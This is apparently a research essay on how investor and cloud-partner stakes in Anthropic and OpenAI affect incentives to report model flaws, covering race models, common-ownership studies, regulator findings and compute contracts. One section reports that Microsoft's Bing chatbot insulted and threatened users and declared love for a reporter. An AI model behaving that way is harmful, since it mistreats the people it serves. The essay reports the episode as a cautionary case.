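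*G* + (1 − *q*) × *A* > *S* + *B*

For a competitor with no stake in the developer and no contracts with it, *S* and *B* are both zero, so any gain to its own product is enough reason to report even a trivial flaw. A purely financial investor such as ICONIQ has no competing product and does not host the model, so it would go to the authorities only to prevent a later and larger fall in the value of its stake.

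### What would a $5 fall cost Amazon?

Suppose that Amazon finds a flaw in Claude and tells the authorities, and that Anthropic's shares fall by $5 when the news comes out. The $5 is illustrative and not an estimate of any real report's effect. Protos reported that the shares closed at $110.76 at the start of December, so the fall would be about 4.5%.

Amazon holds about 1.92 billion Anthropic shares according to Liverance (2026), *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, or 1.94 billion according to the final prospectus. At the lower figure, a $5 fall in the share price would cost Amazon about $9.6 billion. Amazon's convertible notes would lose value too. If all of them converted, Amazon would hold 3.48 billion shares and the loss would be about $17.4 billion, nearly as much as the $18 billion it originally invested. Part of that loss would probably reduce Amazon's reported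 profits. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

Amazon would lose much less in cloud business than on its stake in Anthropic. Liverance put Anthropic's fixed commitment to AWS at about $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current annual sales, and only a flaw that threatened Anthropic's survival would endanger it. The fees that cloud companies earn by reselling Claude are more at risk. Lichtenberg reported that sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, which suggests a total of roughly $500 million a month. If Amazon received half of that, a one-month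 suspension of Claude would cost it $250 million, a small fraction of the loss on its stake.

To make up for $17.4 billion, Amazon's own Nova models would need about $2.9 billion of additional sales every year, assuming that Amazon keeps 30 cents of profit from each dollar of Nova sales and that its shareholders value a dollar of lasting annual profit at $20. That is 9% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026. If Anthropic permanently lost that much business, its shares would probably fall by more than $5.

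With all its notes converted, Amazon would own nearly 24% of Anthropic, so it bears nearly 24% of whatever Anthropic's shareholders lose. Amazon would come out ahead only if its own products captured more than that share of the lost value, which would be hard because OpenAI and Google would compete for the same customers. Amazon would recover a little through its 5% stake in OpenAI. A $5 fall would reduce Anthropic's value by about $73 billion (counting Amazon's unconverted notes as shares), and if half of that moved to OpenAI, Amazon's stake would gain about $1.8 billion.

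The harm avoided by reporting could more easily outweigh the loss. If the flaw led to a disaster that halved Anthropic's share price, Amazon's $386 billion position would lose $193 billion. A report that removed a 9% chance of such a disaster would pay for itself, even if Nova gained nothing and Amazon faced no lawsuits as host. Amazon also couldn't protect itself by selling first, because its agreement with the banks still blocks most sales and insider-trading law forbids selling on the basis of a secret flaw. The size of the stake therefore gives Amazon a strong interest both in getting a dangerous flaw fixed and in avoiding bad publicity.

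Private notice can satisfy both interests. The table compares three invented flaws, using assumed figures and effects. A disaster would cost Amazon $193 billion. A report to the authorities always removes the danger, and it lowers the value of Amazon's stake by $17.4 billion but brings Nova $2 billion. Private notice costs $0.1 billion in legal risk.

Expected cost to Amazon, in billions of dollars (illustrative):

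| Flaw | Chance of disaster if unfixed | Chance of a fix after private notice | Stay silent | Tell only Anthropic | Tell the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.01% | 90% | **0.02** | 0.10 | 15.4 |
| Serious, and Anthropic responds | 5% | 90% | 9.7 | **1.1** | 15.4 |
| Severe, and Anthropic resists | 30% | 20% | 57.9 | 46.4 | **15.4** |

On these numbers, Amazon reports a danger to the authorities only if the danger is large and Amazon does not expect Anthropic to deal with it. Reporting becomes more attractive if somebody else is likely to publish the same flaw soon. If the chance of that is 80%, Anthropic's shares will probably fall whatever Amazon does, and the expected cost of reporting drops from $17.4 billion to about $3.5 billion. It also becomes more attractive if officials keep the warning confidential, because the shares may then not fall at all, but Amazon can't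 be sure of that because it doesn't control what officials do with the information.

### Does owning part of a rival make a race safer?

Ownership might affect how many flaws there are, as well as which ones get reported, because companies in a race have a reason to skimp on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

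In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

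Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

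*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 50%. Adding a third team at full enmity raises it to 83%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They did not discuss shareholdings, but their formula can be extended to them. Suppose Google would get nothing from an Anthropic victory if it owned no shares. Its 13.7% stake gives it 13.7% of the prize if Anthropic wins, so its enmity falls from 1 to 0.863. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so its enmity stays at 1. Even if both companies' enmity fell to 0.863, the chance of disaster in the two-team example would drop only from 75% to 71%. By this calculation, cross-ownership favours safety, but a minority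 stake has a small effect.

The closest formal parallel is a model of donations. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model to companies that promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The losers also value those causes to some extent, so losing is less painful and the companies take more care. If the winner gives away half the prize, and companies regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 62.5% of its original level. In the two-team example, that would lower the chance of disaster from 75% to 60%. An article in Lawfare applied the idea of enmity to today's AI companies and argued that collaboration reduces hostility by making them depend on one another, though it was discussing working relationships, not shareholdings.

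How much it would help to make the prize less important depends on why companies race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons: each company wants to win, and each bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. Gan modelled three companies during a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest.

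Gan then removed the contest for the prize, leaving the other reason in place. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, this closed more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. With a 25% chance, it closed 69%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% in the first case and 44% in the second. These figures depend on an invented scenario in which Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would spend half their computing power on research. Still, they give some reason to think that reducing the rivalry would lower the risk. Gan also found that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. This is a problem for the cross-ownership argument, because Google's stake in Anthropic reduces only Google's incentive to race.

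In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. These patterns came from exploratory analyses, and a laboratory game differs greatly from decision-making in a company. But if companies behave similarly, a competitor's stake in the leading developer could do most to discourage unsafe development when that competitor has fallen behind, because it would then share in the leader's success.

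Lower enmity also weakens a company's incentive to expose a rival's flaws, because the company loses less if the rival wins. In the investor's calculation, a larger stake increases *S* but doesn't change *G*. Cross-ownership could therefore make models somewhat safer while making third-party reports rarer.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 75% to 83% if each team knows the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. An investor that tests a developer's models learns a good deal about their capabilities. This is a reason to keep some test results from competitors, but not to hide flaws, because a report can describe a failed safeguard without revealing how close the developer is to its next breakthrough.

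### Do companies with shared owners disclose more?

None of these models has been fitted to data on companies that own parts of each other, so the best evidence comes from other industries. In *Disclosure incentives when competing firms have common ownership*, Park, Sani and colleagues (2019) studied what listed American companies tell investors beyond the legal minimum. They searched 54,541 company observations from 1999 to 2015 for companies in which one investor held more than 5% and also held more than 5% of a competitor.

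Common ownership increased disclosure of earnings forecasts by 8.8% and of capital-spending forecasts by 12.9%, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019). It generally had no effect on how much sensitive information companies blacked out of published contracts, although they blacked out less in industries where common ownership was widespread. To check that ownership was the cause, the researchers also studied mergers between financial institutions, which changed who owned the companies for reasons unrelated to disclosure.

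Park and colleagues proposed two explanations for why companies with shared owners disclose more. These companies may worry less about giving information to competitors, and they may consider how their disclosures benefit the owner's other companies. Another of their results, described by MIT Sloan, fits the second explanation. When less public information was available about one company, others with the same owner disclosed more.

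Pawliczek, Skinner and Zechman (2019) suggest in *Facilitating Tacit Collusion through Voluntary Disclosure* that public forecasts can help competitors coordinate, for example by holding back production, and check that the others are keeping to the arrangement. In that case, more disclosure would be a sign of weaker competition rather than greater openness.

Both explanations concern forecasts, which differ from safety problems. One company's spending forecast can be useful to its competitors and their shared owner, but news of a dangerous jailbreak in Claude could make customers and regulators suspicious of ChatGPT as well. Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an owner that considers its whole portfolio might prefer Anthropic to warn OpenAI quietly. The result on blacked-out contracts is also a reason for caution. Those contracts contain the kind of information that companies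 most want to keep from rivals, and common ownership usually made no difference there.

An owner with stakes in several AI developers has good reason to prevent disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, regulators tightened the rules for offshore drilling generally, not just for BP. A catastrophe involving Claude could likewise bring stricter rules for OpenAI and for Amazon's own models, so Amazon would lose on those as well as on its stake in Anthropic. This gives Amazon a reason to get flaws fixed. But a near miss that becomes public can also lead to stricter rules, so Amazon may have a reason to keep near misses private.

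Product recalls would be a closer comparison for safety reporting than forecasts, because a company that recalls a product admits a fault. Companies with stable institutional shareholders tend to have fewer and less severe recalls, and to act earlier when something goes wrong. But a stable shareholder may not own any competitors, so this is little evidence about the effect of common ownership.

### Why start-ups avoid investors from their own industry

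A developer may also keep safety problems from an investor because the investor is a competitor. Start-ups face a similar problem with corporate venture capital, which is money that large companies invest in them. The large company has to see an invention to judge it, and can then copy it.

Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, examined 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s. Where intellectual property protection was weak, a start-up was less likely to have a corporate investor if its invention targeted the investor's industry. They called this the paradox of corporate venture capital, because the investor best able to understand an invention is also the one its inventor has most reason to fear. They thought the same problem might affect research alliances and technology licences.

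Frontier developers have accepted investors from their own industry because they need the computing power, but they still fear being copied. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help them compete, and that reselling Claude gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the FTC, said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

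The start-up study suggests that developers will be careful about what they share with such investors. A full account of a jailbreak may reveal how a model's safeguards work, and it gives a competitor's sales team something to use. Anthropic might therefore tell Amazon less than it would tell a security researcher with no product to sell. A start-up in the 1990s could protect itself by choosing another investor, but a developer whose models already run on its investor's machines can't easily do that, so it is more likely to limit what the investor learns.

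### The dispute over airline fares

Owners may affect how a company behaves even when they give no instructions. The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, several of which have the same large investment funds as shareholders. In 2018 the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported that fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines had more owners in common. They argued that an airline has less reason to undercut rivals that its shareholders also own.

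Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, disputed the result. The original measure of common ownership combined data on who owned the airlines with each airline's market share on each route. When they replaced the ownership data with artificial data, the link to fares remained, but it vanished when they replaced the market shares instead. They concluded that market shares had produced the correlation. They also showed that it weakened under other assumptions about bankrupt airlines, which mattered because at least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters from 2001 to 2014.

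The original researchers, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, found a flaw in that test, which they explained in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022). The supposedly fixed market shares changed whenever an airline entered or left a route, which happens often. If two airlines share a route equally and one leaves, the critics' method sets its share to zero but keeps the other's at 50%, even though the remaining airline now has the whole route.

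After correcting this, Azar and colleagues again found that fares rose with common ownership. They measured common ownership by the weight an airline would give to its rivals' profits if it served its shareholders' whole portfolios. When that weight rose by 10 cents on the dollar, fares were about 0.6% to 0.85% higher. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) linked higher fares to common ownership within the airline industry and lower fares to common ownership across industries. It also linked lower fares to common ownership by the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

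The correction answers the critics' main test, but the newer results suggest that the effect depends heavily on who the owners are. Applying the airline findings to Amazon and Google is therefore risky. The airlines' shareholders were mostly funds that could vote their shares but did not run airlines themselves. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares, but they supply, resell and compete with Claude.

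Shareholders without votes can still influence a company by talking to its managers or threatening to sell. When Dennis and colleagues assumed that airline shareholders worked through these channels instead of through votes, the link with fares was no longer statistically significant. Amazon can't credibly threaten to sell most of its stake before late 2027. If it influences what Anthropic reports, it is more likely to do so as a supplier and reseller than as a shareholder. But Amazon needs no influence over Anthropic to decide whether to report a flaw itself, and the value of its stake bears directly on that decision.

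## What can investors and cloud partners see, demand or block?

Amazon's contracts with Anthropic help determine how much Amazon knows about flaws in Claude, and therefore what it can report. The contracts also affect what Anthropic would lose by admitting a problem or withdrawing a model for repairs. Most of these agreements are secret. The fullest public accounts come from competition regulators in the United States and Britain, which used their legal powers to obtain the documents.

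### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal papers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by the agency's technology staff, describes the findings. The documents run only to September 2024. The staff disguised many details to protect trade secrets, so many findings refer to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

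Several of the partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of the developer's core technology, which includes models, training methods and source code. Some also gave it the right to test or sell that technology. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud provider looked at weekly trends in its partner's revenue. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

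An engineer with this kind of access may notice a weak safeguard that an ordinary customer would miss. But the access also gives the developer a reason to be guarded. One of the five companies described a risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

Confidentiality clauses usually let an investor make disclosures that the law requires, but no law requires an investor to report a developer's safety problem. If Amazon volunteered confidential test results to officials, Anthropic might be able to sue it for breach of contract. Amazon could more easily report a jailbreak that it found using the same access to Claude that any customer has.

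At least one partnership gave the cloud provider's executives a right to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one promised advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until July 2024. When Microsoft gave up the seat, a company spokesperson told reporters that Microsoft would keep receiving information through regular stakeholder meetings, meant in part to improve "collaboration across safety and security".

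Some contracts also restrict how a developer releases its models. The FTC's staff found one that effectively stopped the developer from launching a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. That could hinder a cautious release, in which the developer starts with its own customers, whose use it can watch closely, and opens the model to the cloud provider's customers later. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that checks on customers' identity vary between sales channels, which may make it harder to keep out malicious users.

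### Why Britain cleared the partnerships

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, examined the same three partnerships. A minority investment can count as a merger there if it gives the investor "material influence", meaning a real ability to affect the other company's commercial policy. If the investor then moves from material influence to de facto control, the ability to decide that policy, that counts as a new merger.

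The CMA could act on influence over a target only if the target's British turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in Britain. It normally has four months to open a full investigation once a deal is complete and the important facts are known.

| Partnership | Decision | Influence over the developer | Why the CMA could not act |
|---|---|---|---|
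| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Turnover and market share were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Google lacked the necessary influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | A high level of influence, but not control | The influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |

According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon may consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on "significant business issues" and raise concerns about those issues. The CMA blacked out the list of issues, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a failed safeguard or a delayed release. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* also describes Amazon's right to early notice if anyone might take control of Anthropic, so that Amazon can make a counteroffer. None of these rights lets Amazon veto a safety decision.

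Google has similar consultation rights under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that these rights were unlikely to give Google material influence on their own. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing from more than one supplier and sold Claude through more than one channel. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly technical, but the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

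That is fairly good evidence about ordinary business decisions in 2024, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic would handle a serious safety problem now that its computing commitments to Google total at least $121.3 billion. The turnover test would also be easier to meet today, because Anthropic's British sales would be roughly £100 million if they made up just 3% of its 2025 revenue. But the CMA could still open a case only after a new deal or a rise in an investor's influence.

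Microsoft had much more power over OpenAI. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's computing supply to put "significant pressure" on the company. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its position. The published decision leaves out most of the details.

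The CMA still decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere in January 2025. OpenAI had also raised money from new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA stressed that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

Neither the FTC nor the CMA set out to study safety. The FTC asked about contracts, exclusivity, competition and the investors' influence over business decisions. It did not ask about safety tests, incidents or whether investors were free to go to the authorities. A question about decisions to launch or discontinue products could have revealed a release postponed for safety reasons, but the published findings describe no such case. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial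 products. The CMA did not separately assess the claim about safety work.

The inquiries established that investors can have detailed knowledge of a developer and considerable leverage over it. Whether that leverage discourages the developer from admitting a problem depends on the terms of the deal, starting with how the investor pays.

### What happens when funding depends on milestones?

In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. It agreed to pay $10 billion immediately and the other $30 billion if Anthropic reached certain milestones, Nolan reported. The companies did not publish the milestones. If they concern revenue or product launches, a safety problem that delays a launch could also delay the money, which would give Anthropic a financial reason not to report the problem.

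Suppose reporting a flaw postpones the $30 billion by three months, and Anthropic could borrow the same amount in the meantime at 9% a year, the rate on its notes to Broadcom. The delay would cost about $675 million in interest. If an unreported flaw had a 10% chance of coming out anyway, a developer that cared only about money would report it only if exposure would cost more than $6.75 billion.

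Losing the investment altogether would cost Anthropic less than $30 billion, because it could sell the shares or notes intended for Google to someone else. If the safety problem had lowered their price by 10%, they would bring in $27 billion, leaving Anthropic $3 billion worse off.

Milestones put less pressure on a developer that can raise money elsewhere. Anthropic's listing and the private placement brought in more than $107 billion, over three times the conditional part of Google's investment. Investors may also waive their conditions, as Amazon did when it paid OpenAI in full before either of the reported triggers had occurred. But a developer deciding whether to report a flaw can't count on a waiver, particularly if the flaw annoys the investor.

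An investor could reverse this incentive by making payment depend on independent safety tests or on prompt reporting of incidents, so that the developer would lose money by hiding a problem. The large investments in Anthropic and OpenAI have no publicly known condition of this kind.

### Paying for computers during a pause

Compute commitments make it expensive to take a model off the market. Customers generally pay Anthropic based on how much they use Claude, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth slowed, the company could run short of cash and become more likely to default on its financing agreements, according to the prospectus, as reported by NDTV Profit. When Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion, about 80% of that was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited by IBTimes UK.

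Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about $5.6 billion of revenue and $0.6 billion of adjusted operating profit a month. If Anthropic withdrew a model that brought in 30% of its revenue, and customers did not switch to its other models, it would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue a month. If its costs did not fall, the $0.6 billion monthly profit would become a loss of $1.1 billion.

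Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing, so a month's withdrawal would hurt its results without threatening its survival. A pause of a year or more would be much harder, because about $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within a year.

Postponing the next model usually costs less than withdrawing one that customers already use. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and use the spare machines to serve customers or run safety tests. Falling behind competitors may be a bigger drawback, and Anthropic would still have that reason not to pause if its computing contracts were cheaper. thezvi read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

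Contract terms that suspend a developer's payments during a safety pause would still help, and suppliers might be able to offer them at little cost. According to the FTC, one cloud provider noted in internal documents that its risk was limited because, if its AI partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself. While computing capacity is scarce, a supplier could do the same during a safety pause. A contract could therefore suspend the developer's payments for as long as the supplier had another use for the machines. Anthropic's contracts with the three large cloud providers contain no general provision of this kind.

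Fixed contracts give some protection to a developer that wants to report a problem, because they also bind the supplier. Amazon can't easily respond to an embarrassing disclosure by taking away capacity that Anthropic has already booked. It has more room to retaliate over things the contract leaves open. Anthropic gave examples of this kind when it warned that its suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. According to NDTV Profit, it said the cloud providers could favour their own models when they set prices, decide how prominently to display products, integrate models into other software or allocate computing power.

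The prospectus describes this as a commercial risk and does not suggest that a supplier has threatened Anthropic over a safety report. Even without a threat, if Anthropic expects to need more chips next year, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that allocate them.

### Can SpaceX take back the computers it rents to Anthropic?

SpaceX trains its own Grok models and rents computing power to Anthropic. Under the original contract from May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either party could leave with 90 days' notice, according to an extract from SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) published. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described a shorter basic lease of 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk said that SpaceX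 had asked for the short term and that, if computing power became scarce, it "might need it back at some point".

The two companies have since expanded the deal. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it received all the capacity in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about twice its average monthly bill for all computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If the expanded deal still lets SpaceX leave with three months' notice, a competitor can take away a large share of Anthropic's computing power.

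Musk also claimed in a post on X that SpaceX had the right to take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release did not include this condition. Musk had explained in another post, quoted by Willison, that he agreed to the lease after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity.

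If the contract contains such a clause, it gives Anthropic another reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to conceal harm that has already occurred. An honest incident report could give SpaceX grounds to cut off Anthropic's access to the computers. SpaceX would benefit from doing so, since it would weaken a competitor and free computers for Grok. If SpaceX can end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice, the clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act immediately.

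The SpaceX contract still makes it easier for a developer to pause, because Anthropic too can leave it from March 2027. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google protect it better against being cut off, but require it to keep paying. Either kind of contract can therefore put pressure on a developer, depending on whether it is more afraid of losing its computers or of paying for ones it doesn't need.

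### What did Microsoft lose if OpenAI declared AGI?

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended partly on a judgement about how capable a model was. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the technology, but the CMA confirmed that the licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI.

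Declaring AGI would give OpenAI back sole control of its most valuable technology, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would need systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This definition reduced OpenAI's freedom to declare AGI, but it had little to do with how dangerous a model was.

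The clause may have discouraged openness about capabilities. Wired reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations* (2025) that OpenAI researchers had written a paper setting out a five-level scale for measuring progress in general AI capability. One of Wired's anonymous sources said people at OpenAI had cited the Microsoft partnership as a reason not to publish it. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect the relationship. The paper did not warn about a dangerous model, but this is still one of the few reported cases in which an investor's contract may have affected what a developer published about its models.

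Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms of their partnership when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

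A declaration of AGI would no longer have deprived Microsoft of OpenAI's models, so Microsoft had less reason to play down what they could do. But both companies still had money at stake, because OpenAI would keep revenue that otherwise went to Microsoft if the panel verified AGI. The panel made it harder for either company to settle the question in its own favour.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what remained of this incentive. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, however far its technology advanced. It can now describe a model as extremely capable without putting those payments at risk. Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through other clouds. The revisions did not require either company to report safety problems, and Microsoft kept its own rights to deploy OpenAI's models.

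### How has Microsoft used its influence over OpenAI?

A licence can weaken a developer's control over safety by letting a partner release a model that the developer would rather hold back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a November 2023 interview quoted by the FTC that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Two disputed releases had already tested how Microsoft and OpenAI shared responsibility.

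OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned of this from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a long OpenAI board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

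The tests in India became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described them to the New York Times. He had heard from others that the safety board had not approved them in advance. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After investigating further, it confirmed that some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

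Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety policy at OpenAI, testified about the episode in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Campbell did not think the model had posed a great danger, but worried about the precedent, because the companies would need to follow their own procedures when models became more powerful. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the companies had handled safety properly.

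Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot to a wider audience in February 2023. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom* that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too fast. OpenAI staff thought the model needed more training to reduce false and bizarre answers. Microsoft went ahead, and within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened users and declared its love for a reporter. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. It argued publicly that it could improve such an unfamiliar product only by letting people use it.

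In both episodes, the investor had its own product to launch and was less cautious than the developer, whereas the usual worry is that investors will persuade a developer to keep quiet. In the Bing case, OpenAI knew of the risk and told Microsoft privately, but did not stop the launch. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest funder and its only supplier of computing power, so a public warning could have seriously harmed OpenAI. That may explain why OpenAI did not give one, but it does not prove that Microsoft caused the silence, because the public record does not show whether OpenAI considered a public warning.

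Microsoft's influence was more visible in November 2023. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman to lead a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered them all jobs. OpenAI announced Altman's return on 21 November and replaced most of the board.

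The CMA examined internal documents and described Microsoft as influencing these events but not driving them. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board and organised the petition themselves. Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors. It was consulted about the new board only through Altman and did not have the decisive say over who joined.

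Nadella gave a similar account at the Musk trial, testifying that the directors had never properly explained the dismissal to him and calling their handling of it amateurish. OpenAI commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under pressure from profit incentives.

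The dismissal was therefore not a clear case of an investor overruling a board that had stopped a dangerous release, but it does show that Microsoft could help to undo a board's most important decision without a vote or a board seat. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, computing power and a licence to continue their work. An investor with only money to offer could not have done the same.

### Could cloud providers monitor developers for the government?

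Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers take more responsibility for safety by acting as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, somewhat as banks do when they check their customers and report suspicious payments. Because so few companies can supply enough computing power to train a frontier model, a regulator could learn about most large training projects from these providers.

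Under the proposal, cloud providers would protect models and data centres from theft, keep records of large-scale computing, verify that customers followed the rules, and in some cases enforce the rules by restricting access. They could do much of this without reading a customer's data. A provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and patterns of use can help distinguish training a model from running one for users. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a limited version. It would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained certain large models, so it would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic.

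When a cloud provider owns part of its customer, the stake affects some of the four roles in Heim and colleagues' proposal more than others. Amazon has a strong interest in protecting Claude from theft, because a theft could reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. But if thieves got in through one of Amazon's data centres, Amazon would have reason to keep quiet to protect both that investment and its reputation as a host.

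Cloud providers' records of how much computing a developer uses are easier to trust, because providers need accurate records to charge their customers. Auditors can also compare bills, electricity consumption and computer logs, all of which reflect the developer's use of chips. Amazon's stake in Anthropic might tempt it to understate how much computing Anthropic used, but Amazon would struggle to do so for long without being caught.

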